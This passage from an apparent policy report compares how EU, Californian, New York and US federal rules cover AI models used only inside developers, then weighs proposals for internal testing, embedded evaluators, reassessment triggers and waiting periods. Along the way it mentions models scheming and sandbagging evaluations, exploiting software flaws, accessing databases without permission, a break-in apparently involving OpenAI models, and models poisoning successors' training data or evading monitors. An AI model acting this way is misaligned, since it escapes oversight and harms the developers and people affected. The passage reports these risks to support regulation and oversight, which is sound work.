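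Pistillo sets out the analogy's limits. Size is a poor guide to whether work is scientific, because the particle accelerator at CERN is enormous and plainly scientific. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to classify, since a new learning method may begin as pure theory and end up in the next commercial model. Still, a company would find it difficult to argue that a model meant to improve its products has a solely scientific purpose.

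Pistillo reads Article 2(8), which exempts work done before deployment, as no longer applying once staff start using the model. The exemption would then cover the training run and early tests but not the months of in-house use that follow. It is unclear how it applies to a model that gets more RL after staff have started using it. The developer could call the new checkpoint a new model still in development while its engineers keep using the old one.

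### What a covered company owes in Europe

Whether the rules cover in-house use matters less for a model that the company will eventually sell in Europe, because the Article 55 duties then cover the model's whole life, including development before release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life and to go ahead with development or use only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

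The most informative document is the Model Report, which a signatory prepares when it places a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to build or check other models, and outline how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The company must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gets new tools. The company sets its own risk tiers and standard of acceptable risk.

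For a model that never leaves the company, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to see mainly the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. They accept Pistillo's argument that integration brings most internal models within the Act, yet they treat a market release as the only trigger for the Model Report. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if a model in internal service counts as placed on the market, its provider owes the report too. Otherwise, the provider may owe nothing for that model.

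The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an unreleased model therefore has a reason to take Pistillo's reading seriously even if it thinks a court would reject it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, explicitly addresses internal use. It became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law places the fullest duties on a "large frontier developer", a developer of such models whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million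 in the previous year.

The count includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. A model can therefore cross the threshold during RL, while employees are already using it. A developer that builds several models on one pretrained base, as OpenAI did with o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, apparently has to count the base's compute towards each model.

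SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is for the third party to help develop or evaluate it. This is narrower than the meaning of release used here, and Anthropic could perhaps have argued that its first outside pilot users of Mythos Preview were evaluators. A developer that deploys a model must publish a transparency report, which for a large developer includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but use by the developer's own staff does not trigger this requirement.

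Other duties do apply to a model that stays in-house. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company chooses what to promise, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each promise it breaks. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, and far less for the leading ones.

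Large developers also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks and communicates in writing. If Mythos Preview was over the compute threshold, a summary on the three-month schedule could have arrived after the model's six weeks in-house had ended.

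The public will not see these summaries. An earlier draft of the bill required public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally, but legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The same changes dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's analysts still thought the summaries particularly important, because the worst risks may emerge well before deployment and transparency reports cover only released models.

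Another of those changes limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which considerably affects internal models. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and each report must indicate whether the incident involved internal use. But the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category until someone was hurt.

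The July break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. Nobody died, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the damage reached the catastrophic threshold or if its models had used deception to subvert its controls. The clause on deception excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not their willingness to escape, so the exclusion may not apply, though the company could have argued that it did. The state's public-records law does not cover incident reports, so outsiders cannot use the office's files to settle the question.

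### California's first year

On November 10, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long review of how California is carrying out SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes the law as a way of producing evidence. Because companies know most about their models, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the results, which public bodies then check. Over the year, risks that had been hypothetical were documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

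California still relies more on trusting companies than on checking them. Ziosi and colleagues think the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models, must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Basic questions are still open, such as how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

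The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, has also had little time to build expertise. The first AI science advisers at the office and at the state's technology department started work in July 2026, according to the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST, 2026). The office's first yearly report, due on January 1, 2027, will contain anonymised information about incidents (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law does not require it to mention the summaries on internal use. After a year, outsiders have almost no evidence of whether that part of SB 53 works.

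Newer Californian laws do not change this yet. SB 813 creates a scheme of approved auditors that no developer has to use, and AB 1405 will require auditors to register from 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On November 18 the governor's office published recommendations for binding standards and oversight during training (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these are proposals, and SB 53 remains the law.

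### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The maximum is now $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for a later one.

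The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of SB 53, including the definition of "deploy", the rule that later RL counts towards 10²⁶ operations, and the confidential summaries on internal use. The differences are small but mostly favour the regulator. A developer's framework has to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. A developer that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. New York defines such an incident as California does, so the stolen model would go unreported there too.

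New York also requires developers to identify themselves. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is the only one of these rules that sets a condition on building or using a model in-house. The condition is easy to meet, though. The statement covers the company's names, addresses and main owners (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and does not have to mention any model. The new office can write further reporting rules, so it could require more without new legislation.

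### The federal bill and the June 2026 order

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Kwon and Casper find a mismatch between two of its provisions. One requires every developer of a covered advanced system to join a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. That could include a developer that uses its system only in-house, if internal research counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce. The other provision forbids companies to deploy a system without complying, but defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that never released its system could therefore ignore the department's requests without breaking that prohibition.

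According to the Lawfare article on the administration's licensing practice, the executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the government went beyond voluntary measures and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the framework's access period is counted back from release, so it doesn't cover a model with no release date.

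### One model under every regime

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. It has signed the EU's Code, and its earlier models make it a large frontier developer in both California and New York. In March 2027 it finishes training a new model with 8×10²⁵ operations. Staff in all three offices use the model for AI research from April. In May, more RL adds 4×10²⁵ operations, for a total of 1.2×10²⁶. The company either releases the model in September or never releases it.

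| Regime | April: research use begins | May: more RL | September: release | If never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Pistillo's reading | Model counts as placed on the market; Model Report due | Update the report if capabilities change materially | Update the report if needed | Same duties as in April and May |
| EU AI Act, narrow reading | Risk assessment, if the company plans a release | Same | Model Report due | Probably nothing for this model |
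| California, SB 53 | Model is under 10²⁶, so not yet covered | Framework applies; assessments go into the next confidential summary | Public transparency report | Framework and confidential summaries only |
| New York, RAISE Act | Company's disclosure statement must be on file; model not yet covered | As in California | Public transparency report | Framework and confidential summaries only |
| Federal Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Probably under the threshold | Code, data and weights on request | No release without compliance | Requests possible, but no release to block |
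| June 2026 executive order | Nothing | Nothing | Voluntary government access up to 30 days earlier | Nothing |

The two state laws leave a one-month gap because they define developers and models differently. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has used or intends to use enough compute, but a model becomes a frontier model only when its training has actually used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the company had planned the May run in advance, the state might argue that the model was covered in April, but the wording of the laws would favor the company. If the May run had added only 1.5×10²⁵ operations, the total would have been 9.5×10²⁵, and neither state law would have applied to the model even after its release. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and the model passed it during pretraining.

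The public would learn almost nothing about the version of the model that is never released under any of the regimes. Officials in California and New York would receive summaries that they cannot publish, and European officials would receive a full report only if Pistillo is right.

### How the three gaps hold up

Kwon and Casper argue that these laws share three weaknesses in how they handle internal models. It is unclear which models the rules cover, companies assess models at fixed times even though the models keep changing, and regulators lack the information needed to notice a problem. They wrote this in January 2026, before New York had finished its law.

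The criticism that coverage is unclear is fair for the EU but overstated for the two states. It rests on reading the undefined word "extensively" as the threshold at which duties on internal use begin. In both states' texts, the word appears in only one of the ten topics that a framework must cover. It doesn't appear in the topic on managing the risks of internal use, or in the duty to send summaries. The phrase "any assessment" is the more serious loophole, because a company has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and how often it makes them depends on its own framework. A developer that promised to assess each new model once, before staff first used it, might have nothing to add about the invented model after its May training.

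The criticism of fixed assessments holds up better. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. No single change is large enough to require disclosure, but by March the system can do things the assessment didn't cover. The states' answer is the quarterly summary, but at Anthropic's recent pace a lot can change in a quarter. The Code is better designed for this because it ties updates to changes in the model rather than to the calendar, but the provider decides whether its earlier safety case has been materially undermined. Counting RL compute helps only when the total first crosses the threshold. After that, a developer can double the compute without any new duty under either state law.

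Kwon and Casper worry that regulators may not know which companies to question, and they credit New York's disclosure statements with helping. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the companies with $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations are at present few and well known, and both states make them publish a framework. However, officials cannot find out which models those companies have. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress included a model that outsiders know only as Model 4, and neither state requires a developer to list such models.

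Officials also receive summaries, and neither law lets them inspect the underlying results. METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on examples withheld from the public, which suggests that access to those results matters. An official with only a summary would be in much the same position as the public. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith.

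That leaves employees as the most likely source of a correction. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger, even when the company has broken no law. A researcher who trains the model and notices the same danger is protected only by the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protection before the bill passed, and Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act.

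## Proposals to assess, report and audit internal use

Several proposals would give officials, outside evaluators or the public more information than the confidential summaries that state laws require, while still letting companies use their models internally. The proposals differ mainly in what prompts a developer to act and who learns the result. These differences largely determine whether anyone outside the company would notice a gain from reinforcement learning (RL) or AI-assisted research.

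### Testing before staff use a model

In their 2025 report for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues propose that when a company decides to use a highly advanced system internally, it should test the system before staff get access. The tests would cover dangerous abilities and, at a minimum, scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while hiding them from its developers. A scheming model could deliberately do badly on every other test, so the other results would mean little without this check.

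The test results would determine how freely staff could use the model. A few teams, such as security researchers, might get full access while the sales department got little or none, and the company might cap the share of critical code that the model writes by itself. An Internal Deployment Team would report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would make the final decisions. The board could consist of outsiders or of a team inside a government agency. Employees with access would get a system card before using the model. A government agency, but not the public, would get the card, the test results and the company's emergency plans.

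Anthropic kept training Claude Mythos Preview after opening it to staff, so tests run beforehand would have covered only the early version. Stix and colleagues partly address this by having the board ask for regular updates on a system's capabilities, especially if the system stays in use for a long time and keeps changing. The board would notice a gain from reinforcement learning only if it asked often enough. It could also review usage daily, which would show models taking on more of the research, a sign that a gain is coming though not a measure of one.

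Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage companies to share information by offering them energy or better security in return. A company that already has enough of both would have little reason to accept.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, and argue in it that the model is safe to use. The rule could cover a later checkpoint of the same model, or a successor that is more capable because of better methods rather than more chips. But the developer would decide what counts as "substantially" more capable or riskier.

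### What developers would disclose

A reporting requirement does little good if companies can file vague reports. Charnock and colleagues criticize laws and earlier proposals for requesting information on internal models without specifying what it should cover. They propose questions in four categories. The last column of the table below gives examples of where a capability gain might show up.

| Category | What a developer would disclose | Where a gain might show |
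|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, scores on benchmarks of AI research, share of computing power spent running internal models | Scores rise after more RL |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Models work alone for days, and experts review fewer changes |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to make models fool the monitors, scores on misalignment tests | Monitors that caught the old checkpoint miss the new one |
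| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, how often the company revises its practices | Revisions fall behind new checkpoints |

Developers would report benchmark scores at every major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Mythos Preview was in-house for only six weeks before Anthropic announced it, so the 90-day limit would not have applied. Anthropic would have had to report scores in that time only if it counted the model's arrival, or one of its later checkpoints, as a major update.

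The usage questions are the most valuable part of the proposal. A benchmark score shows a gain after it has happened, but if a company lets models change its training pipeline with less and less human review, that is evidence about its next model before the model exists. Companies would also be least willing to publish these answers. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of computing power or workflows could expose a company's strategy and push rivals to automate faster. They propose publishing summaries, sometimes after a short delay, and giving the details to regulators or to third parties who have signed confidentiality agreements. They concede that this can't protect a company from a regulator who dislikes what it finds.

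There is some evidence that showing details to capable outsiders improves safety. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security for internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A published summary would probably not have revealed them.

Charnock and colleagues also draw on a 2025 report by Acharya and Delaney, who were concerned that internal models could be stolen or sabotaged, or could use their access to poison their successors' training data. Acharya and Delaney proposed regular reporting, together with third-party evaluations or oversight bodies. The reports would show a capability gain only at the next due date, but an outside evaluator with access between reports might find it sooner.

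In March 2025, METR advised the US government to prepare for mandatory reporting of training runs and deployments above a certain scale, in case circumstances came to warrant it. It also recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their research. A scale threshold would catch a large RL run if the rule counted RL as training. Measuring automation separately matters because the threshold would miss an improvement in methods that took little compute.

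The demand has since spread beyond organisations that specialise in AI. Toh (2026) wrote *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute better known for its work on elections and the courts. He argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

### Why some evidence has to be public

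Most of these plans send the sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted evaluator. METR has also proposed a way to keep the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity rather than for METR, explains why informing the public matters. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims.

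Accountants audit a company's books against agreed standards, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might escape human control. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If only a company and its chosen evaluator see the evidence, the rest of the field cannot help develop a good standard.

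The dispute over Anthropic's pace of research supports her argument. Outsiders could recheck METR's benchmark trend from published data, but not its estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI. However, relying on public evidence does not determine when companies publish it, so it would reveal capability gains soon enough only if they published continuously or after every important change.

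### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A model may do its worst damage during internal use, such as by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and evaluators cannot test those by prompting a finished model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. However, OpenAI's slowness to connect the attack to its own models is good evidence for the point about procedures.

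An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company accept a team of embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic, which he runs, to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training pipelines as well as finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Stix and colleagues had earlier cited resident inspectors at nuclear sites.

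This arrangement needs no trigger because evaluators have continuous access. If a company extends an RL run, an evaluator can see the change and ask for new tests the next day. The arrangement is also the only proposal that has already produced a measurement of AI-assisted research. That measurement, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, relied on interviews and internal data that no disclosure form would have collected.

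Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

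Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious users and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see the material on the public's behalf and share their reasoning with it. How much the public learns depends on the redaction terms, which have changed.

METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about misalignment under the older arrangement and published the review on October 20. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

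For the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR had far more access and better terms. Anthropic could still redact material, but METR could disclose when the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Yet the public got less of the evidence than it did for the October review, because METR had seen more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

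The November assessment gives METR's verdict and roughly describes what kind of evidence is missing, but readers can't check the reasoning behind the verdict. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain, which is when other readers would have been most useful.

Outside Anthropic, the closest thing to a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in late September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project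 optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei has described the Accord as advocating steps similar to his own, but the Accord does not require external auditors to be embedded in the company. A company could keep its pledge by hiring an audit firm once a year to check that its controls exist. That firm would have little chance of noticing an internal model checkpoint that staff used for three weeks.

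### Turning voluntary access into law

Over the past six months, Anthropic's legislative proposals have come closer to covering internal use. In June, Anthropic (2026) called on governments to require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents on an ongoing basis. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that this would go beyond the laws of California and New York by requiring regular public risk reports on a developer's overall position. Because these reports would address the whole company, they could cover unreleased models, but they would appear on a schedule, regardless of what had happened to the models in the meantime.

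By November the proposed trigger for risk assessments had changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that Anthropic had long supported assessments for commercially released models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei's outline for legislation would require one every time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators, regulators or both.

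The earliest check in any of these proposals is an assessment at the start of training, when there is not yet a model to test. Assessors could only forecast the model's abilities, and forecasts of particular dangerous skills are poor. They could still learn something about AI-assisted research, because a company puts its accumulated improvements to use when it starts a new training run. Assessors could ask how many of those improvements came from models and how much the company expects to gain from them.

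When a company assesses a model at internal deployment, there is something to test, but RL may continue afterwards. The number of assessments depends on what counts as a new model. Mythos Preview was a series of snapshots, and a company could reasonably treat all of them as one model and assess it once.

Two other parts of the outline would help to cover that interval. One would mandate testing by government agencies, or organisations they license, for risks in areas including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The other would require every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Testers could share their findings with the government. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as releases, subject to a defined administrative process. That power and his proposed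 limits on the speed of AI development go beyond scrutiny.

The prospects for legislation are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might be willing to cooperate on AI safety.

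### What company policies promise

Outside California and Europe, the main rules on internal use are the ones companies write for themselves. METR compared twelve companies' safety policies and found several shared elements, including security for model weights, safeguards on deployment and conditions for halting it. Weight security protects a model as soon as it exists. The deployment safeguards and halting conditions cover internal use only if the company counts use by its own staff as deployment.

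Anthropic's policy covered internal use by 2025. Stix and colleagues cite its commitment to safe use by employees as well as customers, and its thresholds included the ability to do AI research autonomously. The version in force since July 2026 adds a threshold for a doubling in the pace of research. This is the company commitment that applies most directly to AI-assisted research, and it does not depend on any one model or release. A doubling is hard to measure, as shown by the argument over whether a 1.97-fold increase qualifies.

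OpenAI's policy focuses on what a model can do. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework covered any agentic system, including "significant agents deployed only internally". The top capability level calls for safeguards during development, so an RL gain that brought a model to that level would have consequences before release, as OpenAI's finding on Astra's hacking ability shows. OpenAI now also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. But a model below the capability thresholds could speed up research considerably without triggering any capability-based safeguards.

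The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its critical capability levels for machine-learning research. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and the company already reviewed one before releasing a model that had reached any of its critical capability levels. The extension targets the right activity, but a small team using a very capable model might not count as large-scale.

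All three companies decide when their own thresholds apply. In California, however, the attorney general can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

### A reassessment rule, worked through

Several of these plans depend on words such as "major", "substantially" or "new", which a legislature could replace with numbers. For example, a law could require a developer to repeat its full risk assessment whenever a model's total training compute had risen by at least 25% since the last assessment, or its score on a fixed general index had risen by at least 3 points. The developer would make the first assessment when staff started using the model, check both numbers every ten days, and send the results to a regulator. Staff could keep using the model throughout.

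The hypothetical developer from the discussion of RL can serve as a test case. It pretrained a model with 5×10²⁵ operations and adds 10²⁴ a day through RL, and staff start using the model on day 20 of RL. The scores below are invented, as are the results of a hacking test in which the model tries 100 times to write a working exploit.

| Day of RL | Total operations | Index score | Exploits in 100 tries | Rise since last assessment | Rule requires |
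|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7×10²⁵ | 150 | 1 | – | First assessment |
| 30 | 8×10²⁵ | 151 | 2 | 14%, 1 point | Nothing |
| 40 | 9×10²⁵ | 153.5 | 3 | 29%, 3.5 points | Reassessment |
| 50 | 10×10²⁵ | 154.5 | 40 | 11%, 1 point | Nothing |
| 60 | 11×10²⁵ | 156 | 45 | 22%, 2.5 points | Nothing |

By day 40, the model has improved considerably through RL while staff were using it, and both numbers have crossed their limits. Under the rule, the regulator therefore finds out even though the model has not been released.

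The rule fails on day 50, when the model has learned to write exploits but has gained only one point on the general index, which gives hacking little weight. The run ends on day 60 with both numbers just under their limits, so nobody has to assess the finished model, even though it is far more dangerous than the one the regulator knows about.

Tighter limits help only partly. Halving both, to 12.5% and 1.5 points, raises the number of required reassessments from one to three, on days 30, 40 and 60. The rule still requires none on day 50, when compute has risen by only 11% since day 40, so the regulator would learn of the hacking ability ten days late. A 90-day backstop like the one Charnock and colleagues suggest would not help here, since the whole period lasts forty days.

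A better addition is a limit on the dangerous skill itself, such as requiring reassessment once the model writes 10 exploits in 100 tries. This rule would have triggered reassessment on day 50. The limit should be an absolute number, because a rule based on doubling would have triggered it on day 30, when the count rose from one to two, probably by chance. Limits like this protect only against skills that somebody thought to list.

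Chance affects the general score too. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro was about 7 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for one score and 2.5 for the difference between two independent scores. With errors of that size, a later checkpoint that was no more capable than an earlier one would still score at least 3 points higher about one time in nine, and a true rise of exactly 3 points would measure as less than 3 half the time. Running the same tasks on every checkpoint reduces this error because some of it cancels.

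The compute limit is easier to measure, but it can miss capability gains when RL is efficient. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero used far too little compute to reach a 25% limit, so only a capability limit could have caught the model's gain in maths.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL begins, would be an even worse trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested it as one basis for common limits on AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea and considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the RL stage. In the example, it would be the same on day 60 as on day 20.

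AI-assisted research raises a different problem because it can improve a model without extra compute. Suppose the developer's models help it find a method that doubles what each operation achieves, and the developer trains a successor with the same 1.1×10²⁶ operations. If the rule compares the successor with the last model assessed, compute has still risen by only 22%, so the compute limit does not apply. The index score would probably jump by several points and trigger an assessment, but only once the successor was good enough to test. The law could measure compute by what it achieves rather than by the number of operations. Regulators would then need the company's estimates of its algorithmic progress, which are among the figures Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

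Even with a well-designed limit, a slow assessment gives outdated results. If the assessment that begins on day 40 takes two weeks, its results arrive on day 54, when staff already have the day-50 checkpoint. An embedded evaluator could shorten that delay by watching the run and repeating the quick tests on each new checkpoint. The evaluator could also check that the developer tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, since a half-hearted test is the easiest way to stay under a limit on scores.

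## Proposals to delay internal use or require public release first

A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for certain internal work, usually building its successors, for a fixed time after training so that the model can be checked first. A reassessment rule, by contrast, lets staff keep using a model while assessors check it. Several people proposed waiting periods in the second half of 2026, and some of their proposals would also require the company to release the model to the public before its own researchers could use it.

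### What each proposal would block

Amodei included a waiting period in his November outline for legislation. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei sees the use of AI in AI research as a spectrum, and he intends the wait to draw a line between its two ends. Companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and speed up the arithmetic on their chips, which he considers unremarkable. He thinks no company should attempt the other extreme, in which a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding.

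Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model immediately, and Anthropic describes the step as an experiment (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei has said the company may add days over time (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*).

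Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) contains the most detailed design. For each checkpoint, her rule requires the developer to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and file it with an auditor. Staff may then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an auditor could later check, without holding the weights, whether the file in use is the registered one.

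In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues) that companies use for AI research only models that finished training some months earlier, "perhaps 9 months". This was one of four options for slowing AI development. The others were a temporary pause, rules on how companies divide their computing power, and a risk ceiling enforced by outside assessors.

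Patel accepts Amodei's waiting period but would start it only at public release, so that no model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. A week earlier, Brinton had proposed the simpler rule that companies could use only publicly released models for internal research.

| Proposal | What it blocks | When the clock starts | Length | What the company may still do |
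|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for legislation | Using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones | After training | 60–90 days, which an agency could extend | Other internal work |
| Anthropic's trial | Research aimed at making future models more capable | After training | 14 days | Safety, security and other internal work |
| Wang | All internal use except safety testing | When the developer files the hash | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Safety testing, more training of the same weights, emergency use with permission |
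| Lifland and colleagues | AI research with newer models | When training finishes | About nine months | AI research with older models |
| Patel | Using the model to build its successor | At public release | 90 days | Testing the model and building its safeguards |
| Brinton | Internal research with unreleased models | No clock | Until public release | Internal research with any released model |

Under these proposals, the wait to use Claude Mythos Preview for AI research would have ranged from 10 days to nine months. This example assumes that its training ended on February 24, 2026, when most of Anthropic's staff got access, and that Anthropic filed the hash that day. Researchers could have used the model to build successors from March 6 under Wang's 10-day wait, from March 10 under Anthropic's 14 days, and from a date between April 25 and May 25 under Amodei's proposed law. The nine-month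 lag would have kept it out of AI research until November 24. Because Mythos Preview was never generally released, the release rules would have made researchers wait for Fable 5. Brinton's rule would have let them start on June 9, when Fable 5 came out. Patel's 90 days would have ended on September 7, or on September 26 if the clock had stopped while export controls kept Fable 5 off the market.

### What a wait costs

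Research does not stop during a waiting period, because staff go on using the previous model. The cost therefore depends on how much better the new one is. Suppose research runs at 2.0 times its old pace with the new model and at 1.8 times with the previous one. In a 60-day wait, the company makes 60 × 1.8 = 108 days' worth of progress at the old pace instead of 120. It can make up the missing 12 in 6 days once it has the new model, so the wait sets the company back by 6 days. In general:

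delay = W × (1 − v_old / v_new)

W is the length of the wait, v_old is the pace of research with the previous model, and v_new is the pace with the new one. In the table, v_old stays at 1.8 while the new model improves.

| Pace with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.4 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 2.4 | 3.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
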